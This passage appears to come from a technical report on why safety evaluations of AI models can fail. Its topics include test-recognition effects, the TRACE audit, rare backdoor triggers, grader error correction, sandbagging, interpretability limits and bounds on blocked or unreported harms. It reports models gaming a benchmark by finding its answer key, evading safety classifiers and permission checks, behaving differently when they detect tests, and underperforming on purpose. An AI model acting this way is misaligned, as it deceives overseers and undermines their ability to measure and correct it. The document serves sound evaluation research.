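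The formula only rearranges the definition of ED. Calculating ED requires P_D, and anyone who already knows P_D doesn't need ED. The example is therefore only as reliable as the outside evidence for the −20 points.

### Four types of claim and the TRACE audit

How much damage ED does depends on what the developer claims. *The Evaluation Differential* divides claims into four types:

| Type | Typical claim | What survives |
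|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The model can write this exploit" | The claim, under the conditions tested |
| ED-degraded | "The model completes 70% of such tasks in use" | A range, or a bound if the direction of ED is known |
| ED-inverted | "The model schemes in at most 10% of runs in use" | Only the rate in tests, because the rate in use is above the limit |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate ED | A weakened claim, plus a statement of what evidence would settle it |

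Upper limits can also be stable. If testers make conditions worse than in real use, so that P_T is at least P_D, the test rate is a valid upper limit on the rate in use. But they need evidence that the conditions are worse for that model, because a model that becomes more careful under obvious attack could behave worse with ordinary users.

ED can also make a model look more capable than it is. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions looked like they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, then found and used its answer key. Users' real research questions have no answer key, so performance on the affected questions probably overstates what the model can do for users.

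To sort a claim into one of the types, the paper proposes an audit called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation):

1. Write the claim in measurable form, with the behaviour, the scoring rule and any threshold.
2. Build test-like and deployment-like contexts for the same tasks. Ask raters to tell them apart without knowing which is which, and list the cues that distinguish them.
3. Collect any other evidence of test recognition, including what the model writes and, if the developer gives access, its internal activations.
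4. Run the tasks in the deployment-like contexts on the same model version and estimate ED. Then remove the cues one at a time to see which of them change the behaviour.
5. Restrict the claim to what the evidence supports, and publish the original and restricted versions side by side.

If the auditor can't build a defensible deployment-like context, the claim is undetermined. Sometimes the auditor lacks only money or access. In other cases the task, such as a competition problem or an invented emergency, has no real counterpart to imitate.

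The audit of the work by OpenAI and Apollo Research supports the claim that training reduced covert behaviour in tests, but not in real use, because part of the reduction depended on the models' reasoning about being tested. The audit also doesn't show that the models exceed an acceptable rate of covert behaviour in real use, because the published report gives no suitable threshold and nobody reran the tasks in deployment-like contexts.

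### What makes a context deployment-like

TRACE partly assumes what it is supposed to establish. Let P_R be the rate in the auditor's imitation of deployment. The quantity of interest can then be split into two parts:

P_T − P_D = (P_T − P_R) + (P_R − P_D).

The audit measures only P_T − P_R. It provides no data on P_R − P_D, the gap between the imitation and real use, so the auditors have to assume that this gap is small.

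Suppose the model from the scheming example distinguishes the imitation from real deployment and schemes in 5% of those runs too. The audit then measures an ED of zero, and the claim of at most 10% passes, although the true rate is still 25%. A large measured difference is good evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the context, but a small one is little evidence that it doesn't unless the imitation is convincing.

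The raters in step 2 don't solve this problem, because they compare the test-like contexts with the imitation. The auditor should also mix imitated sessions with real ones and check whether people or the model can tell them apart. TRACE recommends trying several versions of deployment, which would expose a result that depends on one questionable choice. But if the model can distinguish all of them from real deployment, the results will still be wrong even though they agree.

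Li and colleagues found that the choice of deployment data matters even when the transcripts are real. They had six models judge coding sessions from real use, with scores running from 0 (deployment) to 1 (test). Sessions written by Claude Opus averaged 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models, and all the judges showed the same pattern. Which model wrote a session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. An auditor who tests Gemini with sessions written by Claude could therefore mistake a difference in writing style for a difference between testing and deployment.

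The effect remained even after the researchers used the model under test to regenerate the last nine messages of each conversation. They recommend using real sessions from the same family of models, but an auditor may not have such sessions before release.

How realistic a test looks to a person may not predict whether a model suspects it is being tested. In *SayDo*, models suspected a test in 19% of single-message hazardous episodes, but in only 6% of those in which they controlled a simulated robot step by step. They rarely mentioned the simulation, even though its camera images were not photorealistic. Most of the suspicion came from one model, so other models may react differently.

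If a developer builds the imitation and alone decides what counts as deployment, it can choose a version that favours its claim. *The Evaluation Differential* therefore recommends that outside auditors be able to challenge that choice.

Data from real use avoid the need to imitate deployment. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks disabled. This figure includes only the cases the monitoring caught, and Anthropic's staff may use the model differently than its customers do.

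### A theorem about models that react to testing

Santos-Grueiro's theorem, covered in the discussion of collisions, concerns two systems, θ and θ′, that match on everything tested but differ elsewhere. This problem becomes more serious once models can recognise tests. If *z* is any information available to the model that correlates with being tested, then to match on everything tested, θ and θ′ need to match only for the values of *z* that occur in testing.

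No test can then distinguish the two systems, because every possible record of a conversation is equally likely under both. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of each message from the tester and each response from the model, averaged over *z*, and all of these factors are the same for both systems.

If behaviour were fixed, a tester could reduce the problem by drawing requests at random from real use. This doesn't work when behaviour depends on *z*. Even if the tester sent every request that users have ever sent, θ′ could behave well in all those tests and badly on the same requests in use, because *z* has changed.

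The result is conditional. If the model is too simple to use *z*, or if *z* carries no information about whether the model is being tested, a test can determine behaviour in use. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that well-behaved models are deceptive or that testing is useless. One objection is that training favours simple behaviour and would rarely produce a model that behaves differently in tests and in use. Santos-Grueiro shows that a developer can easily train such a model on purpose, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

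The same paper limits how much a model's behaviour can change. A model can respond to being tested only through the information it receives, so

V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any response, and I is the information, in nats, that *z* gives about which of the two the model is in. If I is 0.005, no response can be more than 10 points more common in one setting than in the other.

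This limit is easier to state in terms of classification accuracy. If the best possible guesser, shown equal numbers of test and real contexts, is right only 55% of the time, then the rate of any behaviour can differ between testing and deployment by at most 2 × 55 − 100 = 10 percentage points. That is much too loose for a company that wants to claim a harm rate below 1%. To limit the difference to one point, its tests would have to be so realistic that no guesser could be right more than 50.5% of the time. The company can't prove this just by failing to find a better guesser, because one might still exist.

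Current tests fall far short of this. The best AUROC in *EvalDetectBench*, 0.89, implies that the shares of the two groups scoring above some cut-off differ by at least 53 percentage points. The lowest, 0.76, implies a difference of at least 31 points. A model whose behavior depended on this ability to tell the groups apart could therefore act very differently on the two sets of transcripts. Some of this gap comes from differences in the tasks, so it may be smaller for matched tasks.

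### Triggers that rarely or never occur in tests

Even a model that can't recognise tests may behave worse in real use, because the inputs that trigger misbehaviour may be rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on very few snowy roads and then bought in a region where it often snows. The lower bound from the discussion of collisions, (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, covers such cases. Here *m* is the number of random tests, ε and δ are the probabilities of the trigger in tests and in real use, and L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger.

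The proof compares a safe model with one that misbehaves only on the trigger:

1. The two models respond identically to inputs without the trigger, so one test can distinguish them with probability at most ε.
2. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the *m* tests contains the trigger, and the results favour neither model.
3. The harm in use differs by at least δL between the two models.
4. An estimator that can't tell them apart must be wrong by at least half that distance, at least half the time, for one of them. This gives the factor of one quarter.

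In the earlier example, the trigger appeared in one test input in a million and one real input in ten, and L was 1. In 100,000 tests, the chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. More tests reduce the minimum error, but only if ε is above zero:

| Tests | Chance of meeting the trigger if ε is one in a million | Minimum error if ε is one in a million | Minimum error if ε is zero |
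|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 2.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 | 2.5 points |

If ε is zero, the two models form a collision, and the harm in use is not identifiable. If ε is one in a million, the harm is identifiable, provided the tester also knows how common the trigger is in real use and can reweight the results, but 100,000 tests are too few to measure it. Running more tests eventually solves the problem of a rare trigger, but if the trigger never occurs in the tests, the company has to change what it tests.

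Real testers can also adapt, choosing each input in light of earlier results. Srivastava proves a lower bound for them as well:

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This is less worrying than it looks. The construction scatters the triggers at random, so they are as rare in use as in tests, and with the same numbers the figure is about 0.00002 percentage points. The construction doesn't show that an adaptive tester would miss a trigger that is common in use.

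Srivastava needs an assumption from cryptography to get that stronger result. The model secretly checks whether two parts of an input match, and whoever supplies the inputs in deployment has a key for producing matching pairs. Testers don't have the key and can't run the check, so they have practically no chance of finding a match, however cleverly they search. If they could run the check, they could create a match immediately.

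A deliberately planted backdoor might work like this, but an ordinary trigger such as snow doesn't. A tester who suspects that a car has trouble in snow can test it in snow, which raises ε from one in a million to 1. For such triggers, thinking of the right condition therefore helps far more than running more random tests.

### What access to the model's internals adds

Developers, and auditors with enough access, can also look at a model's activations. Srivastava considers a *probe*, a program that uses the activations to predict whether the trigger is present. Suppose it flags 80% of inputs with the trigger and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If it flags 17% of inputs from real use, the trigger must be present in 10% of all inputs from real use, since 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17%.

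This works only if the probe's accuracy is known and is the same on inputs from real use. A tester who has never seen the trigger doesn't have the examples needed to measure that accuracy. The method also needs a sample of real inputs. A tester with such a sample could run the model on it and grade the answers without using a probe, unless the model could detect that this was a rerun. Much of the advantage in Srivastava's setting therefore comes from the real inputs, not the probe.

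Srivastava also derives how many samples the method needs, but the derivation relies on a faulty correction for the probe's mistakes. Suppose the probe is correct on 80% of inputs with the trigger and 90% of those without. Suppose also that half of all inputs contain the trigger, and that harm is 1, the maximum, on those inputs and 0 on the rest. The average harm on inputs with the trigger is then 1, but the correction gives 1.12.

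A model's internals may be more useful for changing its behaviour than for observing it. Researchers can find the activations that represent "this is a test", suppress them and repeat the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study in which researchers had trained a model to behave differently in tests, so they knew how it behaved outside them. Adjusting the model's activations made it behave in tests as it did with real users.

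The rate measured after such a change equals the rate in deployment only if the change removes the model's whole reaction to testing and affects nothing else. The result may be too favourable if the model still partly recognises the test, or too harsh if the change also damages its judgement.

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It found that suppressing test recognition modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model may therefore be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic points out that checking for a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would run the same check on real attempts and be just as careful. thezvi remarks that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to rerun real misuse attempts from the logs with and without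 the suppression. If the model cooperates more often with the suppression, the same mechanism probably protects against misuse in real use.

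## Graders that make mistakes and traits that cannot be seen

Most of the calculations so far assume that the grader labels every output correctly. Real graders miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. If nobody knows how often each kind of error happens, even unlimited tests on real users' requests can't determine the harm rate.

### How a grader's errors change the harm rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a grader that either flags an output or passes it. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The flagged outputs are the harmful ones it catches plus the harmless ones it flags by mistake, so

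observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

The study records only the observed rate, which leaves three unknowns. If the grader flags 5% of outputs, all of these worlds fit:

| True harm rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 95% |
| 3.8% | 80% | 98% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 5% | Any |

Without further assumptions, the identified interval runs from 0 to 100%. If the company can show that sensitivity is at least 50% and specificity at least 95%, the interval shrinks to between 0 and 10%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for language-model graders.

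If the company knows both error rates exactly, it can solve the equation for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 5% of outputs, the corrected estimate of the share that are harmful is (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 3.8%. The denominator, Youden's J, is the rate at which the grader flags harmful outputs minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method requires a nonzero J. A grader with a J of zero flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about harm.

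Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader usually overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the grader above, the two errors cancel at a true rate of 9.1%. Harm rates are often well below that, where false alarms outnumber missed cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%.

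### Labelling a sample by hand

The usual way to learn a grader's error rates is to have people label some of the same outputs. Many testers check only the flagged outputs, because they are few and contain most of the obvious mistakes. Suppose the grader flags 5% of outputs, and 61.5% of those are harmful. Then at least 3.1% of all outputs are harmful, but the other 95% are unchecked, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.1% to 98.1%.

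*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows that checking only flagged records can be badly misleading. A language model labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the non-remote postings, so a check of flagged postings would have made the model look very precise, but it missed 55% of the remote ones. The remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught, because better-paid jobs had longer postings that mentioned remote work only once. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. A safety grader could similarly miss harmful passages in long agent transcripts, and the worst harm may also occur in those transcripts.

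The hand-labelled sample therefore has to include unflagged outputs, and the analysis has to weight each group by its share of all outputs. Suppose the company labels 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged outputs and finds that 615 of the flagged ones and 8 of the unflagged ones are harmful. Unflagged outputs are 19 times as common as flagged ones, so those 8 count as 152, and the estimated sensitivity is 615/767, or 80%. Without the weighting, it would be 615/623, or 99%.

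The people who label the sample shouldn't see the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it. The labels also need to be correct. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth, so if people miss a kind of harm, the correction will miss it too.

Even if the labels are perfect, a small sample can't estimate the grader's error rates precisely. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, estimating them from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples gives the corrected 3.8% a standard error of about 1.7 points, however many outputs the grader processes. Using 20 harmful and 180 harmless examples reduces it to 1.4 points, because at low harm rates most of the uncertainty comes from specificity. With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates.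 In one set of results in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity estimate used three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

A result of zero flags is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked customer-transaction agents. The model caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of problem, and in one batch it flagged nothing. Without human labels, that 0% can't put an upper limit on the true rate, because a grader that never recognises the problem would report the same figure. If human labels had shown that the grader catches at least 20% of harmful outputs, zero flags in 300 outputs would put an upper limit of about 5% on the harm rate, instead of the usual 1%. The sensitivity must also be measured in the same unit as the rate, so the share of problem kinds caught can't be used as the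 share of harmful messages caught.

### Error rates that change with the model

Labelling is expensive, so testers may want to measure a grader's errors once and reuse the figures. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the mix of correct and incorrect outputs changes, as long as the grader's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. It fails if some models' outputs are harder for the grader to judge than others'.

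Suppose the grader's specificity is 98% for both versions of an assistant, but its sensitivity is 80% for the old version and 40% for the new one, which phrases harmful answers more politely:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 4% | 6% |
| Observed rate | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 4.0% | 2.9% |

The new version is more harmful but looks safer, and the correction makes the gap between them wider.

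Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions with a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. A comparison that reused error rates across Qwen and Gemma ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, although this gives up some of the savings from reusing labels.

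Safety graders have similar problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders validated on one model's outputs are less reliable on other models' outputs and on outputs distorted by attacks. An attack success rate counts the grader's verdicts, so an attack can change it by causing grading errors. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A single sensitivity for "harm" is therefore an average that changes with the mix of harms.

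### Several graders and no perfect labels

Sometimes nobody can supply reliable labels, for example because the outputs are too technical. Medical and veterinary researchers often lack a perfect test for a disease, and in 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to manage with several imperfect ones. Their method uses the pattern of agreement between tests. If two graders make their errors independently, the share of outputs that both flag is

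true rate × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − true rate) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂),

where Se and Sp are each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Three similar equations cover the other combinations of verdicts. The four shares must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent frequencies.

Two graders in one population leave five unknowns: the harm rate and two error rates per grader. Suppose each grader flags 5% of outputs and both flag the same 2.5%. Two very different worlds fit:

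| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 2.4% |
| Each grader's sensitivity | 50% | 100% |
| Each grader's specificity | 100% | 97.4% |

A second population with a different harm rate can separate them. Suppose the company also grades a riskier set of requests, and each grader flags 10% of the outputs. In world A, both graders would flag 5% of these outputs, but in world B they would both flag 7.6%. The second population adds one unknown, its own harm rate, and three frequencies:

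| Design | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two graders, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two graders, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three graders, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four graders, one population | 9 | 15 |

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes the design with three tests in one population. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions for using two tests in several populations: the populations must have different disease rates, each test must work equally well in all of them, and the tests must be independent given whether the animal is infected. The second condition is hard to meet for AI graders, because the riskier requests will often contain the kinds of harm that are difficult to grade.

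These designs need at least as many frequencies as unknowns, but that isn't sufficient. If the two populations have the same harm rate, the second repeats the first one's frequencies. If one of three graders flags at random, its flags don't help identify the other two graders' error rates. A planner can look for such failures with a profile likelihood, which shows how well the model fits when one unknown is fixed at different values.

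Even a successful design leaves a second, mirror-image solution that fits the data equally well. A harm rate of 4% with a grader sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 98% produces the same data as a harm rate of 96% with a sensitivity of 2% and specificity of 20%, provided every other grader's rates change in the same way. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* notes that outside knowledge usually makes it easy to choose between the two. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) rules out the second solution by assuming that the grader's two error rates add up to less than 100%, so that J is positive.

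### Graders that share blind spots

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for language models. Suppose every grader flags all blatant harm and nothing else. If 2% of outputs are blatantly harmful and another 2% are harmful in disguise, all the graders flag the same 2%. The records would be identical if only 2% of outputs were harmful and every grader were perfect. Adding more graders that miss the same outputs does not remove this collision.

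With four or more graders, an analyst can use the spare frequencies to test whether the independent-errors model fits. But in this example the model fits perfectly and still gives the wrong harm rate. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) likewise warns that passing such a check doesn't prove that the graders are independent.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. The ten together were about as informative as 3.5 independent graders, which matches the standard formula 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). By the same formula, any number of graders with this average correlation would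 be less informative than five independent graders. In up to 28% of comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when a proper analysis did not.

Using a different kind of grading model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models designed for grading, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between graders explicitly, which can improve how votes are combined. But this adds unknowns that no frequency would reveal in the example of disguised harm. Combining a language model with a program that checks what happened, such as whether a file was deleted, is more promising because the two are less likely to fail on the same cases. The company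 will probably still need hand-labelling for harms that only a reader can recognise.

### Willingness and ability

A perfect grader still sees only what a model does. Suppose harm on a dangerous task occurs only when the model is both willing to do it and able to. If willingness and ability are unrelated across tasks, then

harm rate = share of tasks it is willing to do × share it is able to do.

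A harm rate of 2% fits both of these models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | 10% | 4% |
| Able | 20% | 50% |
| Harm rate now | 2% | 2% |
| Harm rate if new tools make it able to do every task | 10% | 4% |

The current harm rate is identifiable, so a company that only wants to know whether the present system is acceptable doesn't need to separate the two traits. It needs to separate them if it plans to add tools or use the result to predict how a more capable successor will behave.

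Without the assumption that the traits are unrelated, the data constrain them even less. A model might be willing to do about half the tasks and able to do about the other half, with an overlap of only 2% of tasks. The share it is willing to do and the share it is able to do could each be anything from 2% to 100%, as long as they add up to no more than 102%.

Recording attempts as well as successes can separate a model's willingness from its ability. If model A openly attempts 10% of the tasks and succeeds at a fifth of those, the data show how often it is willing to try and how able it is when it tries, but not how able it would be on the tasks it refuses. The tester could estimate that from harmless tasks, such as repairing a test network instead of sabotaging it, but would have to assume that both kinds of task need the same skills.

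A model might also deliberately underperform, which is called *sandbagging*. Suppose it completes 30% of the tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities. It could be able to do only 30% and always try, or be able to do 90% and make a real attempt at only a third of those. Leaving aside cheating and lucky guesses, the share of tasks it can do could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

Better prompts, extra tools or further training can raise the lower bound on what a model can do. If the model then completes 60% of the tasks, it can do at least 60% with that help. To claim that it can do *at most* 60%, the company must assume that the model performed as well as it could and that no better method would have raised its score. A low score is therefore weaker evidence for a safety claim than a high score is for a warning.

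Occasionally a model's answers show that it is underperforming. A model that knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. If it gets only five right, it almost certainly recognises the correct answers and avoids them. But a model that aims for 25 would leave no such evidence.

Testing many models on a wide variety of tasks doesn't necessarily separate willingness from ability. Researchers often use factor analysis, which explains patterns in test scores with a few hidden traits. *Discovery*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that the scores determine the link between tasks and traits only up to a rotation. If the analysis finds two traits, they could be willingness and ability or two mixtures of them, and both would fit the scores equally well. The chapter also says that one shared ability can produce data much like those from a network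 of tasks that affect each other directly. Psychologists have the same difficulty with human tests. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* treats it as a case of a general problem in philosophy of science, that evidence often fits more than one theory.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers would like to avoid this problem by finding willingness or deception in a model's internal activations. They can train a probe to predict a property from the activations, or use a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes the activations as combinations of a few *features* that people then try to interpret. Two papers, from December 2025 and February 2026, argue that such readings have their own identifiability problem, and that researchers should state exactly what quantity they are estimating and show that the evidence supports only one answer.

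The December paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is named after a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found apparent brain responses to the people's emotions because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. To look for a similar effect in language models, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights. The probes on every layer of the real model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The words of a review contain enough clues for a probe to classify it even if the network has learned nothing.

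Some results passed the control. BERT's middle layers did better than the randomised copies in a test for grammatical categories, and the final layers of another model did too in a test of place names. Passing this check suggests that training added something to the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

The paper calls an interpretability task identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations fits best, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. In a small example where this fails, a network copies a signal to two internal parts, A and B, and responds if either copy is on. Switching off B alone doesn't change the response, so A seems to explain it, but switching off A alone doesn't change it either. The explanations "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all fit perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out only "A and B", which is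 the correct one.

A different experiment resolves this. The researcher turns A on by hand when there is no signal, and the network responds, which rules out "B alone". Doing the same with B rules out "A alone". If a developer had believed the first result and removed A to stop a dangerous behaviour, the behaviour would have continued because of B. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the possible explanations, and the paper describes finding them as an open problem.

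In the February paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that activations can predict refusals without causing them. The same limitation applies to any probe, whatever behaviour it predicts. Sparse autoencoders have a further problem because many sets of features can reconstruct the activations equally well. One set might have separate features for speech and music, while another blends them. Favouring sets in which few features are active at once narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a single answer. So if one analysis finds a "deception" feature, another that fits equally well might divide it among several features.

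Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how common the problem is. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this partly to unsettled vocabulary, since a word such as "encodes" may or may not imply a cause. Better measures of uniqueness won't be easy to find. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard scores for whether a method has recovered the right variables can be too high or too low when their assumptions fail.

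Some researchers reply that an interpretability tool only has to be useful. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues answer that success on one dataset doesn't show that a tool will work on another, and cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. Both sides have a point, because the evidence needed depends on the claim. If a company uses a probe only to flag suspicious outputs, the probe is a grader, and it needs a known sensitivity and specificity on the outputs where the company will use it, not a unique explanation of how the model works. But if the company claims that its model has no hidden intention to deceive because the "deception" feature stayed inactive, it has to rule out that the model represents deception in some other way.

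## Outcomes that are blocked, unreported or hypothetical

Even a perfect grader cannot assess outcomes that are missing from the data. Some harms go unrecorded because a filter blocked the output or nobody reported the incident. Some safety claims also concern what would have happened under conditions that never arose. The tester can often still calculate an identified interval, which may be narrow enough to support a decision.

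### Blocked outputs

Suppose a company's filter blocks 8% of its assistant's outputs, and 0.5% of the outputs that get through lead to harm. The company wants to know what the harm rate would be without the filter. Write *m* for the blocked share, *p* for the harm rate among outputs that get through, and *q* for the share of blocked outputs that would have led to harm. If removing the filter changes nothing else, then

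rate without the filter = (1 − m)p + mq.

The logs give *m* and *p*, so the outputs that got through contribute 0.92 × 0.5% = 0.46 percentage points. The logs contain no information about *q*, so, like the harm rate of the untested agent sessions, it could be anything from 0 to 100%. The identified interval is therefore 0.46% to 8.46%, and its width is *m*, the share of missing outcomes.

Economists call these Manski bounds. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that Manski derived them in 1990 from the most extreme values an outcome can take. So the method needs an outcome with limits. A harm rate can't exceed 100%, but the financial damage from an incident has no fixed maximum, so the same logs would put no upper limit on the average damage.

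Assumptions about *q* narrow the interval. If blocked outputs are at least as likely to lead to harm as the rest, the lower end rises only from 0.46% to 0.5%. If the company can justify assuming that at most 20% of blocked outputs would have led to harm, the upper end falls to 2.06%.

The company can store and grade blocked text even though it never reached the user. Suppose correct grading finds that 60% of blocked outputs broke the usage policy and the rest were false alarms. If the false alarms would have done no harm, the upper end falls to 0.46% + 0.6 × 8% = 5.26%. Grading the text for policy violations can't lower the upper end further, because the grades can't show whether the user would have followed the blocked instructions or whether those instructions would have worked.

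The choice of target quantity therefore matters. If the company only wants the share of outputs that would break the policy without the filter, it can calculate that from the text alone. If 1% of the outputs that got through also broke the policy, the share is 0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 60% = 5.72%, a single value instead of an interval.

For an agent, some of the text is missing too. If a filter stops a 20-step task at step 3, the agent never produces steps 4 to 20. The company could rerun the task without the filter in a closed copy of its systems, which would produce the later steps but not the reactions of real people.

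If language models grade the blocked text, the company should keep every verdict. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* shows that when several models answer several versions of the same question, the useful information is which models agree across versions, which a count of "harmful" votes would lose.

### Attempted and completed violations

An experiment in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) suggests that counting every blocked attempt as a harm prevented can greatly overstate what a block achieves. The researchers gave two language models control of a simulated bank, with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger payments to get round it. In some runs the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in others it recorded them but let them through. On tasks that required arithmetic before the transfer,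 Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of the runs with blocking, but completed one in 41% of the runs without blocking.

The 41% comes from runs in which the software blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain the gap between the two figures. The gap therefore doesn't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions. If blocking is perfect, it prevents violations in 41% of runs, because that is how often they go through without it.

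Subtracting 41 from 82 also gives 41, but only because 82 is twice 41. If the model had attempted violations in 60% of the runs with blocking, subtraction would have given 19%, but perfect blocking would still have prevented 41%.

It isn't clear why attempts were so much more common than completed violations. In the paper's example, the model had to move $2,000. With blocking on, it tried a single transfer, and with blocking off, it made two transfers of $1,000. The prompt was the same and random sampling was off, so the model's first action should have been the same. The two conditions may have differed in something besides the blocking.

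The study covers one kind of task in a simulated bank, and the 82% and 41% figures come from one model under one kind of pressure. Still, counting each blocked attempt as a prevented violation would have given twice the correct figure. A log with no blocked attempts can also be misleading. In a simulation in Fernandez's *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), the low-risk share of an agent's tool calls fell from 72% to 26%, but the rules flagged nothing because they didn't forbid any of the available tools.

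### Unreported incidents

The number of reported incidents is the true number multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a company receives 100 reports in one quarter and 70 in the next. All of these worlds fit:

| | Incidents, first quarter | Share reported | Incidents, second quarter | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 200 | 50% | 140 | 50% |
| World B | 200 | 50% | 200 | 35% |
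| World C | 200 | 50% | 280 | 25% |

Incidents fell by 30% in world A, stayed level in world B and rose by 40% in world C. Reporting might drop because the company moved the report button, or because users who got no reply stopped filing reports.

To claim that incidents fell, the company has to show that the reporting rate stayed above 70% of its earlier level. If it knows only that people reported between 30% and 60% of incidents in each quarter, incidents could have fallen by as much as 65% or risen by as much as 40%.

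Some kinds of event are also more likely to be reported than others. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) considers doctors who use AI to read cancer scans. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, which may reveal that the doctor would have found it without the AI. A correct diagnosis rarely leads to a review, so few people learn when the AI found a cancer the doctor would have missed. In the paper's invented example, the AI causes 100 missed cancers per 10,000 patients but finds 250 that the doctor would have missed. If reviews uncover 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI and 1% of those found because of it, the records will show 80 harms and two or three benefits.

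For AI companies, the bias could easily run in the opposite direction. A deleted database is hard to overlook, but a user who gets subtly bad medical advice may never connect it with the illness that follows.

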